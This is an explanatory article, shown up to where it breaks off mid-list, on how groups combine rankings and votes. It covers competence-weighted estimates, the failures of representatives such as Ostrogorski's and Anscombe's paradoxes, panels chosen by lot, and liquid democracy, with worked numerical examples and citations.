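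The most likely ranking can still have less than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Suppose A, B and C in the nine-person example are three roof repairs, p is 0.6 for everyone, and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. The Kemeny ranking, B, C, A, then has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and B has a 61 per cent chance of being the best repair. The second figure is more useful if the group will carry out only one repair.

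When competence varies, the best estimate minimises the weighted total distance, with each person's weight proportional to their log-odds. Suppose one of the four people who submitted A, B, C is an expert with p at 0.8. That person's distances now count 3.42 times as much as a colleague's, and the best estimate changes to A, B, C. If the expert is instead one of the three who submitted C, B, A, the best estimate stays at B, C, A. As before, if the expert's weight exceeds everyone else's combined, the best estimate is always the expert's own ranking, because moving away from it adds more to the expert's weighted distance than it can subtract from everyone else's.

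The Mallows model treats every pair as equally difficult before it discards cycles. But people may easily identify the worst repair and struggle to separate the best two. A different pattern of errors can justify a different rule. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, finds that only some familiar rules have a pattern of independent errors under which they give the best estimate. According to *Objective Social Choice*, Borda and plurality both have one when the goal is to find the best solution, but Copeland's method does not. This is only a weak reason to use Borda or plurality, since the group would still have to show that its members make errors of the required kind.

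### How can a group know who is competent?

All these weights require a value of p for each person before the group knows the answer. The most direct evidence of p is a track record on similar problems, but short records are misleading. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right. A group of ten such people has an 84 per cent chance of including at least one who scores that well and so seems to be right at least 80 per cent of the time.

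Berend and Kontorovich examine what happens when a group uses estimated competence in the formula. A person who has answered three out of three questions correctly has an estimated p of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so a lucky beginner becomes a dictator. For short records, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated p minus one half. This prevents the problem but cannot make full use of one outstanding expert. A group can also start with a prior belief about competence and revise it with each answer. If it first treats every value of p as equally likely, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of 0.8 instead of 1.

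*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) addresses the same problem for repeated decisions. It combines about twenty experts and updates its estimate of each one's reliability as results come in. This suits weather forecasts and repairs, where the group soon learns who was right. It would not have helped the two brothers, who were making a single decision about whether to build a sawmill.

When members have no track record, they can rate each other. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. This works poorly if the judges know little themselves. A judge who is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions agrees 56 per cent of the time with an independent expert who is right on 80 per cent, and 52 per cent of the time with an independent colleague who is right on 60 per cent. The judge would have to compare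 a great many answers to tell the expert from the colleague.

Software can look for agreement across the whole group instead. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, estimate competence from each person's average distance to everybody else, a method that also works for rankings. If errors are unrelated, competent people resemble each other because they are all near the truth, while each incompetent person is wrong in a different way. Meir and colleagues show that, for a suitable measure of distance,

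expected distance to others = own error + average error − 2 × shared bias

The last term measures how much a person's bias points in the same direction as the group's. If most tenants suspect the wrong part of the roof, those who share the mistake will look competent, and the roofer who disagrees will look the least competent. Unless the biases are known to be small, the method can reliably tell only a person whose error is more than nine times the average from one whose error is below average.

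People's own confidence is another possible guide. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) gives a jury theorem for agents with calibrated confidence. When calibrated people say they are 80 per cent sure, they are right 80 per cent of the time, so their stated confidence can be used as p in the formula. An overconfident person would receive too much weight.

A group can calculate how sure it must be that a member is an expert before it follows them instead of taking an equal vote. Suppose the group has five members, four of whom are right 60 per cent of the time. The fifth is either an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time or no better than the others. Compared with an equal vote, following the fifth member raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points if they are an expert and lowers it by about 8 if they are not. If the group can only follow this member or take an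 equal vote, it should follow them only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that they are an expert.

### When do representatives beat direct voting?

A group can also use competence without calculating weights, by letting its better-informed members vote for everyone. Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, divide a population into small groups, each of which sends one member to vote. In the most favourable version, every group sends its most competent member. If competence is spread evenly between a and b, the best of K people is right with an average probability of

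(a + K × b) / (K + 1)

Suppose competence is spread evenly from 0 to 0.99. The average is 0.495, so a very large population that votes directly will almost certainly be wrong. If the most competent member of each group of five represents that group, the representatives are right 82.5 per cent of the time on average, and a majority of many representatives will almost certainly be right. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that representatives can approach certainty in this way if and only if some group size gives them an average competence above one half.

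Larger groups send better representatives but fewer of them. In another of their examples, 2,000 people have competences between 0.44 and 0.55. If a tie counts as a failure, the results are roughly these:

| Group size | Representatives | Average competence | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct voting) | 2,000 | 49.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 51.3% | 79% |
| 8 | 250 | 53.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 100 | 54.5% | 79% |

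Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that if the cost of voting is fixed, the best group size stays below a constant as the population grows, even though a larger population could have both more representatives and better ones. The number of representatives should therefore grow in proportion to the population. If each representative instead adds to the cost, and costs and benefits both grow as powers of the numbers involved, the best number of representatives grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the population.

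The model also covers representatives who vote on several issues. If the issues are unrelated and each group chooses its representative based on only one of them, the results on the others can be very bad. The best group size then grows with the logarithm of the number of issues, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is competent on all of them. This supports the idea in Rodriguez's design that people should be able to trust different representatives on different subjects.

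In *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) make selection even easier by assuming a society can find its most competent members wherever they are. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best assembly still contains between about 17 and 50 per cent of the population, and they conjecture the true figure is close to a quarter.

They prove this by considering what happens when two more people join an assembly. The newcomers can change the result only if the correct side was one vote short of a majority and both are right, or if the correct side had a majority of one and both are wrong. Even a much less competent pair can therefore improve the assembly if they are right often enough when the vote is close.

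However, an assembly's ideal size may be much larger than a group needs. In a population of 99 with competences of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, the best person is wrong once in 100 decisions. The five best people, voting by majority, are wrong about twice in 10,000, so expanding the assembly to its ideal size would prevent at most those two errors. Revel and colleagues warn against using this calculation alone to design institutions, since representatives cost money and people also care whether an assembly is legitimate.

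They also compare a direct vote with a dictatorship of the single most competent person. The dictator is more accurate only when the population's average competence is below one half or barely above it. Suppose 10,000 people have competences spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, the best person is more accurate than the whole population if the average is 0.51, but less accurate if it is 0.53. To benefit in the first case, the population would have to identify that person.

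In all these models, the decisive assumption is that people can recognise competence. Take 85 people with competences spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, in 17 groups of five:

| Who votes | Average competence | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 people | 60.0% | 97% |
| The best member of each group | 73.3% | 98% |
| The second-best member of each group | 66.7% | 92% |
| A random member of each group | 60.0% | 80% |

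Choosing the best person each time is one percentage point more accurate than direct voting, while choosing the second-best is about five points less accurate. Direct voting is hard to beat here because the average person is right more than half the time. When the average is below one half, as in the population of 2,000, even imperfect selection can improve accuracy considerably.

Giving each member of the assembly an equal vote also affects these results. If the group knew everyone's competence and weighted their votes by its log-odds, adding an independent person would never reduce the group's accuracy, so the only reason to exclude anyone would be the time or money needed to ask them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) applies the same standard of accuracy to people who choose whether to vote or delegate their vote.

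### Groups and their best members in experiments

Hastie and Kameda, in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine group rules in a simulated environment. Majority and plurality did about as well as averaging everyone's judgements, which takes much more effort. Plurality also did as well as searching for a Condorcet winner. They then combined the answers of real people who had worked separately and found essentially the same pattern.

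One of the nine rules adopted the judgement of the group's best member. A commentary, Cognition and Culture's *long live the majority* (2006), objects that the simulated members and the human participants were all equally expert. Such a group gains little from following its best member. Where expertise varies, the best-member rule might be more accurate than majority voting, but only if the group can identify the expert without losing the benefit. Hastie and Kameda's result is therefore a good reason to use majority voting among people of similar ability, but it provides little evidence about groups of mixed ability, such as a roofer and eight tenants.

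In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues studied complete rankings. They asked 78 students at the University of California, Irvine, 17 questions with known answers. For each question, the students put ten items in order, such as American presidents by date or rivers by length. The students worked separately, and the researchers combined their rankings in several ways. Ten items form 45 pairs, so a random ranking puts 22.5 pairs in the wrong order on average.

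| Ranking | Average number of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most common ranking | 9.67 |
| Best student over all 17 questions | 7.8 |
| Borda | 7.47 |
| Mallows model | 7.29 |
| Thurstone model | 7.29 |

The Thurstone model places each item at a point on a line and assumes that people perceive these points with error, so they confuse neighbouring items more often than distant ones. Steyvers and colleagues also let both models treat some students as guessing. Despite the extra work, the models improved on Borda by only about a fifth of a pair.

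The group's rankings were much better than the average student's and slightly better than the best student's. That comparison favours the best student, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify them. But these were students answering general knowledge questions, and someone who had studied the presidents might have beaten all 78 of them on that question.

The students also seem to have shared errors. The average student ordered about 70 per cent of the pairs correctly. If every pair had been equally difficult and the students' errors independent, a majority vote among 78 students would have ordered almost every pair correctly, but the best group rankings had 16 per cent of the pairs wrong. On the populations of world cities, the average student had 19.3 pairs wrong, little better than guessing, and the combined rankings had 15 or 16 wrong. Adding more students from the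 same university would probably not have helped much.

*A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) applied a similar model to 23 sets of rankings, some of which were predictions. The model's combined rankings were usually more accurate than those of most individuals, and it estimated the individuals' relative expertise surprisingly well without access to the answers. On questions like these, a group may therefore be able to identify its more accurate members before the answers are known.

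In both studies, software combined separate rankings, but members of a real group usually talk and see each other's views. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991), in *Group Decision Support*, tested this kind of interaction with 24 groups of five professionals and managers, who used computer conferences to agree on a solution to a complex ranking problem. Some groups used the software to elect a discussion leader, some received regular tables of each item's mean rank and the degree of consensus on it, and others had both features or neither, with about six groups for each combination.

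The researchers counted a group as collectively intelligent if its final decision was better than any member's decision before the discussion. Leaders increased consensus. In groups without a leader, the tables increased agreement slightly but made it harder for groups to beat their best member. This may be because members moved towards the displayed average, including those whose own rankings had been better. The experiment tested only one way of presenting the figures, and with so few groups the size of the effect is uncertain. Designers still have a reason to withhold mean ranks until everyone has submitted a final ranking.

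## When do representatives rank differently from the people they represent?

On a value problem, no later event shows who was right. Representatives can therefore be judged only by fidelity, which is whether their collective ranking matches the one the whole group would have produced directly. Representatives can fail this test even if they report their groups' wishes honestly. The cause may be how people were divided into groups, or that one representative has to stand in for a group on many problems at once.

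### Nine people in three offices

In the nine-person example, direct pairwise majority produces the ranking B, C, A. Suppose the nine people work in three offices, and each office sends a representative who submits that office's most common ranking.

| Office | Members' rankings | Representative's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| North | A, B, C; A, B, C; C, B, A | A, B, C |
| East | A, B, C; A, B, C; B, C, A | A, B, C |
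| South | C, B, A; C, B, A; B, C, A | C, B, A |

Two of the three representatives submit A, B, C, so that is their majority ranking. A now comes first, although five of the nine people put it last.

This happens because winning an office by two votes to one counts as much as winning it by three to none. A's four supporters are split evenly between North and East, which is just enough to win both. Three of A's five opponents are in South, where two would have been enough, and the other two are outvoted, one in North and one in East. The effect is stronger in larger groups. With 101 offices of 101 people, a solution can win with only 51 supporters in each of 51 offices, about a quarter of all the people.

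The same nine people, grouped differently, could have produced the direct result through their representatives. If three supporters of A shared one office, A would win that office but lose the other two, and the representatives' combined ranking would be B, C, A. If people are assigned to offices by lot and each representative submits the office's pairwise majority ranking, A comes first in 3 cases out of 14, and the other 11 give B, C, A.

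These results assume that the representatives are delegates, who must carry out their group's instructions. A trustee, who may use their own judgement, might do better here. All nine people rank B first or second, which the representatives could discover by discussing their members' rankings with each other. A trustee from East, where one member ranks A last, might then accept B as a compromise, while a delegate from East would still have to submit A, B, C.

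### Can a rule be immune to grouping?

*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2005) defines a property called representative consistency. A rule has this property if applying it within each group, replacing every member's vote with the group's result, and applying it again always gives the same answer as applying it to everybody directly. Under such a rule, nobody can gain by redrawing the groups.

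Very few rules have representative consistency. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) considers rules that accept rankings from groups of any size. With four or more solutions, no such rule can have representative consistency while also treating all people alike, treating all solutions alike, and ranking one solution above another whenever everyone does.

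With three solutions, exactly two rules meet all these conditions. When nobody's ranking contains ties, one of the two rules gives the same result as the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders solutions by the worst place anyone gives them. It would therefore rank B first for the nine people whichever offices they worked in, but a single person could still move a solution to the bottom. Chambers, in *Consistent representative democracy*, finds a similar weakness when people vote for a single solution: the consistent rules amount to letting each person veto certain solutions.

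A group can avoid the problem if its representatives report numbers instead of a winner. Chambers shows that a consistent rule must preserve the exact proportions of support, unless it ignores how many people support each solution. North and East would each report that A beats B by two to one, and South that B beats A by three to zero. The total is five to four for B, as in the direct vote. Pairwise majority, Borda, Kemeny and Schulze can work from such tallies. Averaging people's divisions of support also works, because the average of the office averages, weighted by office size, is the overall average.

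But a representative who only reports a tally makes no decisions, and if the software already has everyone's ranking of a problem, it doesn't need groups. Representatives become useful when people choose them once and let them handle a series of problems, which creates a different source of error.

### One representative for many problems

Suppose two candidates, X and Y, take opposite sides on three yes-or-no problems, and people vote for whichever candidate they agree with more often. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* gives an example by Daudt and Rae with four blocs of voters:

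| Share of voters | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | **Y, 60%** | **Y, 60%** | **Y, 60%** | **X, 60%** |

X wins the election with 60 per cent of the vote and then decides each of the three problems against the wishes of 60 per cent of the voters, a result known as Ostrogorski's paradox. Each of the first three blocs is in the majority on just one problem, and that problem is different for each bloc. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that any two majorities of the same voters must overlap. Even so, there may be no majority that agrees on all the problems.

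*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a stricter version, in which a candidate has majority support on most problems but every voter disagrees with the candidate on most of them. For example, suppose there are three people and five problems. Each person agrees with the candidate on a different two of the first three problems and disagrees on the last two. Two of the three people support the candidate's position on each of the first three problems, but all three vote for the opponent because each disagrees with the candidate on three of the five.

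Anscombe's paradox involves no candidates. In an example from Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, five people vote directly on three problems:

| Person | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
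| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | |

The five people's opinions follow the same pattern as in the first table, with one person for every 20 per cent. The majority wins every vote, yet three of the five people are outvoted on most of the problems. A representative who answered no to all three problems would agree with those three people on two problems each, and with the other two people on none. So it isn't obvious that the direct votes are right and the elected candidate is wrong.

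One way to judge is to count all the disagreements. Out of a possible 15, three yeses produce 6 and three noes produce 9. Voting on each problem separately always gives the lowest possible total, but a group that cares more about how many people are mostly satisfied may prefer another result. Here it could choose yes, yes, no, which matches four of the five people on two of the three answers and produces only 7 disagreements.

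Baharav and colleagues show that a compromise of this kind always exists if everyone gives the problems the same relative importance. At least as many people support it as oppose it, and it follows the direct majorities on problems that carry more than half the total importance. If people's priorities differ, even if there are only two sets of them, the nearest such compromise can be very far from the direct results.

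Large majorities rule out both paradoxes. For Anscombe's paradox with an odd number of problems, more than half the people must lose more than half the decisions, so over a quarter of all votes must be on the losing side. The paradox therefore cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. If the winning side has at least three quarters of the vote on every problem, Ostrogorski's paradox cannot occur either. Similar opinions can also rule out Anscombe's paradox. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41 per cent of the problems.

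Mbih and Valeu (2016) calculated how often the paradoxes arise when every combination of answers is equally likely. Under this assumption, Anscombe's paradox occurs about one time in 24 when a very large group votes on three problems. Real opinions are seldom random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Candidates who are complete rankings

The economist Katherine Baldiga, who later published as Coffman, extended this comparison from yes-or-no problems to rankings in *Representative Democracy and the Implementation of Majority-preferred Alternatives* (2012). In her model, each candidate promises to follow a complete ranking of the solutions whenever a choice comes up, and every possible ranking has a candidate. People prefer the candidate who is more likely to agree with them about two solutions picked at random, which is the one whose ranking has the smaller Kendall distance from their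 own. A majority vote then decides between each pair of candidates.

The model covers only groups whose pairwise majorities form a ranking, with no cycles. If representation is faithful, the candidate who shares this majority ranking should win. A strict test requires this majority candidate to beat every other candidate head-to-head. A weaker test requires only that no rival "covers" the majority candidate, which a rival does by beating the majority candidate and everyone the majority candidate beats. Many majority-based election methods never choose a covered candidate, even when people vote strategically.

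The published version, Coffman (2015), which has the same title, gives these results:

| Number of solutions | Does the majority candidate beat every other? | Is the majority candidate always uncovered? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always | Yes |
| 4 | Not always | Yes |
| 5 to 9 | Not always | Left open |
| 10 or more | Not always | No |

"Not always" means that at least one set of preferences produces a failure. Coffman does not estimate how common such preferences are.

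The majority candidate always beats a rival who differs from the majority ranking on only one or two pairs. With three solutions, the only other rival is the reverse ranking. A majority of people rank the majority's first solution above its last, and all of them are closer to the majority candidate than to the reverse, so the reverse loses too. In the nine-person example, the candidate B, C, A therefore beats all five others. The offices got the wrong result only because they split the election into three.

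With four solutions, a more distant rival can win. Coffman's example, scaled to 1,000 people, compares the majority ranking, A, B, C, D, with D, A, C, B:

| Number of people | Their ranking | Pairs in conflict with A, B, C, D | Pairs in conflict with D, A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 4 |
| 200 | B, D, A, C | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | A, D, C, B | 3 | 1 |
| 201 | C, D, A, B | 4 | 2 |

The candidate who ranks the solutions D, A, C, B wins by 401 votes to 399, while 200 people have no preference. Yet D, the winner's first choice, loses a direct vote against each of the other solutions by about 600 to 400. On average, people disagree with the winner on 2.8 of the six pairs of solutions and with the loser on 2.0. The result doesn't reflect this difference, because someone whose ranking is slightly closer to one candidate's has one vote, the same as someone whose ranking is much closer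 to the other's.

The failure with ten solutions has the same cause as the Anscombe paradox, and Baldiga explains it with a town of 19,000 people and five spending projects, all of which the town can afford. A bloc of 9,000 people wants every project. The other 10,000 people form five groups of 2,000, and each group wants only one project, different from the other groups'. In direct votes, each project passes by 11,000 to 8,000. But a candidate who opposes every project beats one who supports them all by 10,000 to 9,000, because each small group agrees with the first candidate on four of the five projects. To win the election, a representative has to reject some projects that a majority wants.

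Baldiga compares this to vote trading. Each small group gives up its own project in return for stopping the other four. Defenders of representation see such bargains as an advantage because they let people give up what matters less to them to get what matters more. The model treats every project as equally important, so it can't be used to judge whether this bargain is a good one. If the supporters of a new school care more about the school than about stopping the other four projects, they would be better off with direct votes. Choosing a different representative for each subject, as Rodriguez's domains allow, would also prevent the bargain.

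The town is vulnerable because it has two large camps, one that agrees on everything and one united mainly by what it opposes. Baldiga gives a condition that excludes this. No rival can cover the majority candidate if, for every set of five or more pairs of solutions, fewer than half the population disagree with the majority ranking on at least half of the pairs. Software that holds a sample of complete rankings could look for such a second camp before a group commits to one representative.

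Coffman points out that these candidates are delegates, because they must carry out the ranking people voted for. Someone who wants a trustee would not see every departure from that ranking as a failure. Suppose a department sends a colleague to help choose the restaurant for the annual dinner, and the colleague discovers that the department's favourite has no step-free entrance. The department might well have ranked the restaurants differently if it had known. A fair test of a trustee would be to tell the members what the representative learned and ask them to rank again. Without that second ranking, nobody can tell from the votes whether the trustee used better information or followed their own taste.

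### Choosing representatives by lot

A group can also pick its representatives at random. Their views will differ from everyone else's only by chance, and statisticians know how large such differences tend to be. If a share p of a large population supports a solution, the share among k randomly chosen people typically misses p by about

√(p × (1 − p) / k)

For 100 people and an even split, this is five percentage points. The size of the population makes almost no difference, but halving the error takes four times as many people. The chance that a random panel's majority agrees with the population's majority depends heavily on how close the vote is:

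| Panel size | 51% support | 55% support | 60% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 57% | 65% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 401 | 66% | 98% | Over 99% |

Very small panels are therefore unreliable. A panel of three drawn at random from the nine-person example would put A first 40 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the representatives of three randomly formed offices. The panel leaves out six of the nine rankings, whereas everyone helps choose the office representatives.

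A panel's mistake on a yes-or-no problem does little harm when the population is almost evenly split, because either decision goes against the wishes of nearly the same number of people. In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) count the total disagreements between people's wishes and a panel's decisions. In their worst case, a panel of three produces about 32 per cent more disagreements than a direct vote, which happens when roughly 23 per cent of people are in the minority. For a panel of 101, the same calculation gives just under 4 per cent.

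In the town with five projects, a random panel of 101 that voted on each project separately would approve any given one about 95 per cent of the time, while an elected representative would have to reject some of them. The panel's advantage comes partly from voting on the projects one by one. If its members voted on complete packages, the small groups' representatives could combine against the rest, as their voters do in the election.

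Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, extend the analysis to many solutions, using the distance model of distortion. They assume that the panel picks the solution with the smallest total distance to its own members. To keep the expected distortion below 1 + ε, a random panel needs a size that grows in proportion to

ln(m/ε) / ε²

where m is the number of solutions. With ε at 0.1, going from 10 solutions to 1,000 only doubles this figure.

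Any method that picks a small panel without chance can have a distortion of almost 5, even with two solutions, because the people it picks may all differ from everyone else on that problem. If everybody has the same chance of selection, the expected distortion is at most 3. Distortion can be even higher with elected committees. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a result by Jaworski and Skowron for committees that decide a series of yes-or-no problems. If voters only rank the candidates, no method of choosing the committee without chance can guarantee any limit on distortion, because a ranking does not show how often a voter agrees with each candidate.

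These guarantees hold even for the worst possible preferences, so an ordinary election may do much better. A lottery also has some chance of drawing the least representative panel possible. An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture reduces this risk by ensuring that each large cluster of similar people gets seats, while still giving everyone the same chance of selection. In tests on real data, it consistently had lower distortion than a simple lottery, although the simple lottery also came close to the ideal quickly as panels grew.

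Another possible improvement is to weight each panel member by the share of the population that they resemble more than any other member does. Meir and colleagues find that this brings decisions much closer to those of a direct vote when there are few problems, but does harm when there are many. A panel member who resembles a voter on most problems may still disagree with them on the next one, and the weighting gives that member extra influence there too.

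All these calculations assume that panel members keep the views they had when they were chosen. But citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly chosen members of the public, meet to hear evidence and discuss it. If members change their minds, the panel's views are no longer a random sample of public opinion, though they may show what the public would think after the same discussion. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum in which the whole electorate could vote on the question.

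## What happens when people who do not rank pass on their vote?

Direct democracy counts only the rankings people submit, so its result depends on who votes. In 2009 Facebook asked its roughly 200 million active users to vote on new terms of use and promised to accept the result if 30 per cent of them took part. About 600,000 voted, a hundredth of the number required. Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2011), in *Viscous democracy for social networks*, report that 74.4 per cent of the voters preferred the new terms, which Facebook adopted despite the low turnout.

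If Facebook had picked 600,000 users at random, their vote would typically have come within a tenth of a percentage point of the result for all 200 million. But these voters selected themselves, so their votes contain no information about whether everyone else agreed. Delegation tries to supply that information by using what absent people have recorded about whom they trust.

### Standing in for absent members

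In Rodriguez and Steinbock's four-person example, only C and D vote. Their opinions average 0.70, but delegation brings the result to 0.75, the average for all four people. The match is exact because each absent person's vote goes to people whose weighted average opinion equals their own. A passes everything to B, and both hold an opinion of 0.8. B passes a quarter to C, whose opinion is 0.5, and three quarters to D, whose opinion is 0.9, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. If B had given three quarters to C and a quarter to D, the result would have been 0.65, twice as far from the group's average as the result without delegation.

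Rodriguez and Steinbock also simulated networks of 100 people with random opinions between 0 and 1. Each person had the same number of links to others, and the trust on each link depended on how similar the two opinions were:

trust = 1 − |difference between the two opinions|

Only some of the 100 people voted, and the error was the distance between the result and the whole group's average opinion. Delegation reduced this error considerably, especially when few people took part. With high participation there is little error to remove, because 50 people picked at random from such a group miss its average by only about 0.02, compared with about 0.07 for ten people.

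Rodriguez's follow-up with 1,000 people, *Advances towards a General-Purpose Societal-Scale Human-Collective Problem-Solving Engine*, found that delegation worked best when each person had three links and votes were passed on until they reached someone active. Giving each absent person a single delegate, who could not pass the vote on, was no better than no delegation. This is odd, because absent people in that version chose the active person closest to them in opinion, which should have brought the result much nearer to the group's average.

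In *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) ran a larger simulation, with 1,000 artificial networks of 100 people each. A few people in each network attracted many links, as in real social networks, and people tended to link to others with similar opinions. Everyone had the same chance of taking part, and they varied that chance. They measured the distance from the average opinion, as before, and the share of two-option votes that came out differently from a vote by all 100 people. Their graphs show smaller errors with delegation on both measures.

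Most of the votes in this simulation must have been close. When 100 people have random opinions, the split is no wider than 60 to 40 about 96 per cent of the time. Most of the errors counted by the second measure therefore disappoint only a few more people than the correct result would have.

### Do people trust those who agree with them?

In all these simulations, the researchers derived trust from opinions, so the results cannot show whether real people trust those who would vote the same way. Rodriguez and Steinbock call their formula an oversimplification, because people also trust others for their expertise. For example, a tenant may trust a roofer's judgement completely but want to spend half as much on the roof as the roofer would.

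Even if people did trust by similarity, this formula would only partly correct the result. In the four-person example, B would give about 0.44 of their trust to C and 0.56 to D. The result would be 0.71, which removes a quarter of the error. Whom people link to matters more, and the 2009 simulation biased those links towards the like-minded.

Delegation to the most similar voter has better theoretical support. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, describe work by Cohensius and others in which each absent person's vote goes to the active voter with the closest position. Under certain conditions, this brings the result closer to what full participation would have produced than counting only the active voters does.

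In the 2009 simulation, absence was also unrelated to opinion. In a real firm, the night shift may miss every afternoon vote and may want different things from the day shift. Their absence would then distort the result more, and delegation could correct this only if they can give their votes to someone present who shares their views.

### Liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, people either vote or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on together with any other votes they have received. This many-step delegation is the best-known feature of liquid democracy. People can usually choose different delegates for different subjects and take their vote back when they like. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026) find in *Modeling Liquid Democracy* that models of it differ considerably in how they represent delegation, voting and power, so a result about one may not apply to another.

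According to Grossi and colleagues, Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed in 1884 that election candidates could transfer the votes they had received. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that citizens could either vote or delegate, and two years later James Miller imagined a computer system in which they could delegate by issue and change their minds. In 2002, Bryan Ford set out the rules for delegates to pass on the votes they receive. The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback, a platform of this kind, in 2010, and Google tried the method on minor internal decisions for three years.

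Delegations can form a circle in which nobody votes. LiquidFeedback ignores these delegations, and other systems ask the people involved to choose again. Circles seem to be uncommon in small groups. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) reports only four in 62 delegation networks, each between two people who had delegated to each other.

A vote can also reach someone who neither votes nor delegates. To prevent this, people could list several delegates in order of preference, but Kotsialou and Riley show that receiving other people's votes can then be a disadvantage under the standard method. They propose breadth-first delegation, which gives priority to people closely connected to the delegator. Suppose a tenant lists a neighbour first and a cousin second. The neighbour does not vote, and the neighbour's own list leads through several strangers to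 someone who does. Breadth-first delegation would favour the cousin. *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy* (Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer, 2022) proves that some sets of desirable properties are incompatible, so no method can solve every problem of this sort.

Another difficulty arises if people can delegate parts of a ranking. Suppose someone leaves three comparisons to three friends, who rank the solutions A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The first friend chooses A over B, the second chooses B over C, and the third chooses C over A. Each friend has a coherent ranking, but their combined choices give the delegator a Condorcet cycle.

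Pairwise majority can still count these three comparisons. Borda can too, but each solution gets one point, so the vote doesn't affect their order. Plurality and instant runoff can't use the vote because it has no first choice. Rodriguez's design avoids the problem because delegates pass on whole votes. If a person's vote goes to several delegates, the result is a mixture of the delegates' divisions of support, which is itself a valid division.

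### When a few delegates hold most of the votes

A linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party received so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to a *Der Spiegel* article quoted by Kahng and colleagues. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) lists "accidental dictators" among the risks of delegating to individuals. Supporters can withdraw their votes, so these delegates are not dictators in Arrow's sense, but supporters first have to notice how many votes a delegate has accumulated. Kahng and colleagues also cite a study of the party by Kling and others, who found that people with many votes used them reasonably.

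Onward delegation can concentrate votes quickly if people can see who is already popular. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates people who join one after another. When they can see earlier delegations, one delegate attracts most of the early arrivals and ends up with almost all the voting power. The outcome then depends on the order in which people join, and the group loses more votes if its most popular delegates fail. When the software hides the delegations, power stays spread over about ten delegates. If delegates come from a fixed pool of experts and cannot pass votes on, visibility has only a modest effect on how power is distributed overall.

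Hiding delegations also has a drawback. Berinsky and colleagues note that seeing all the delegations helps people decide whom to trust with their vote, since the person they choose may pass it on to someone else, but it also makes people easier to pressure.

The largest organisations that use liquid democracy today run on blockchains, and several control billions of dollars. A member's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they hold, so members start out unequal. Research summarised by PolicyEd, an education website, found that members delegated only 17 per cent of the voting power and that delegates took part in only about 33 per cent of votes. If a delegate's attendance is unrelated to how much voting power they hold, delegation brings in less than 6 per cent of all voting power in a typical vote. Power was still concentrated in a few "superdelegates" because so few others took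 part.

Smaller holders were more likely to delegate than larger ones, so the system gave some of the people with the least influence a way to take part. But delegation was supposed to solve the problem of absent voters, and it does not do so when a delegate skips two votes out of three.

### When better-informed delegates make a group less accurate

Kahng and colleagues show that delegation on an expert problem can make a group less accurate even when every delegated vote goes, as intended, to someone who knows more. In their simplest example, one person is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If everyone delegates to the first person, the group is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever its size. If they all vote independently, a large group is almost certain to be right. The two methods are equally accurate with three people, but with five, independent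 voting is right 83 per cent of the time.

Kahng and colleagues then asked whether a better delegation rule could prevent this. They studied local rules, under which each person decides by looking only at the people they know and at which of them are more competent. They set two conditions:

- Positive gain: in some large groups, the rule must beat direct voting by at least a fixed margin.
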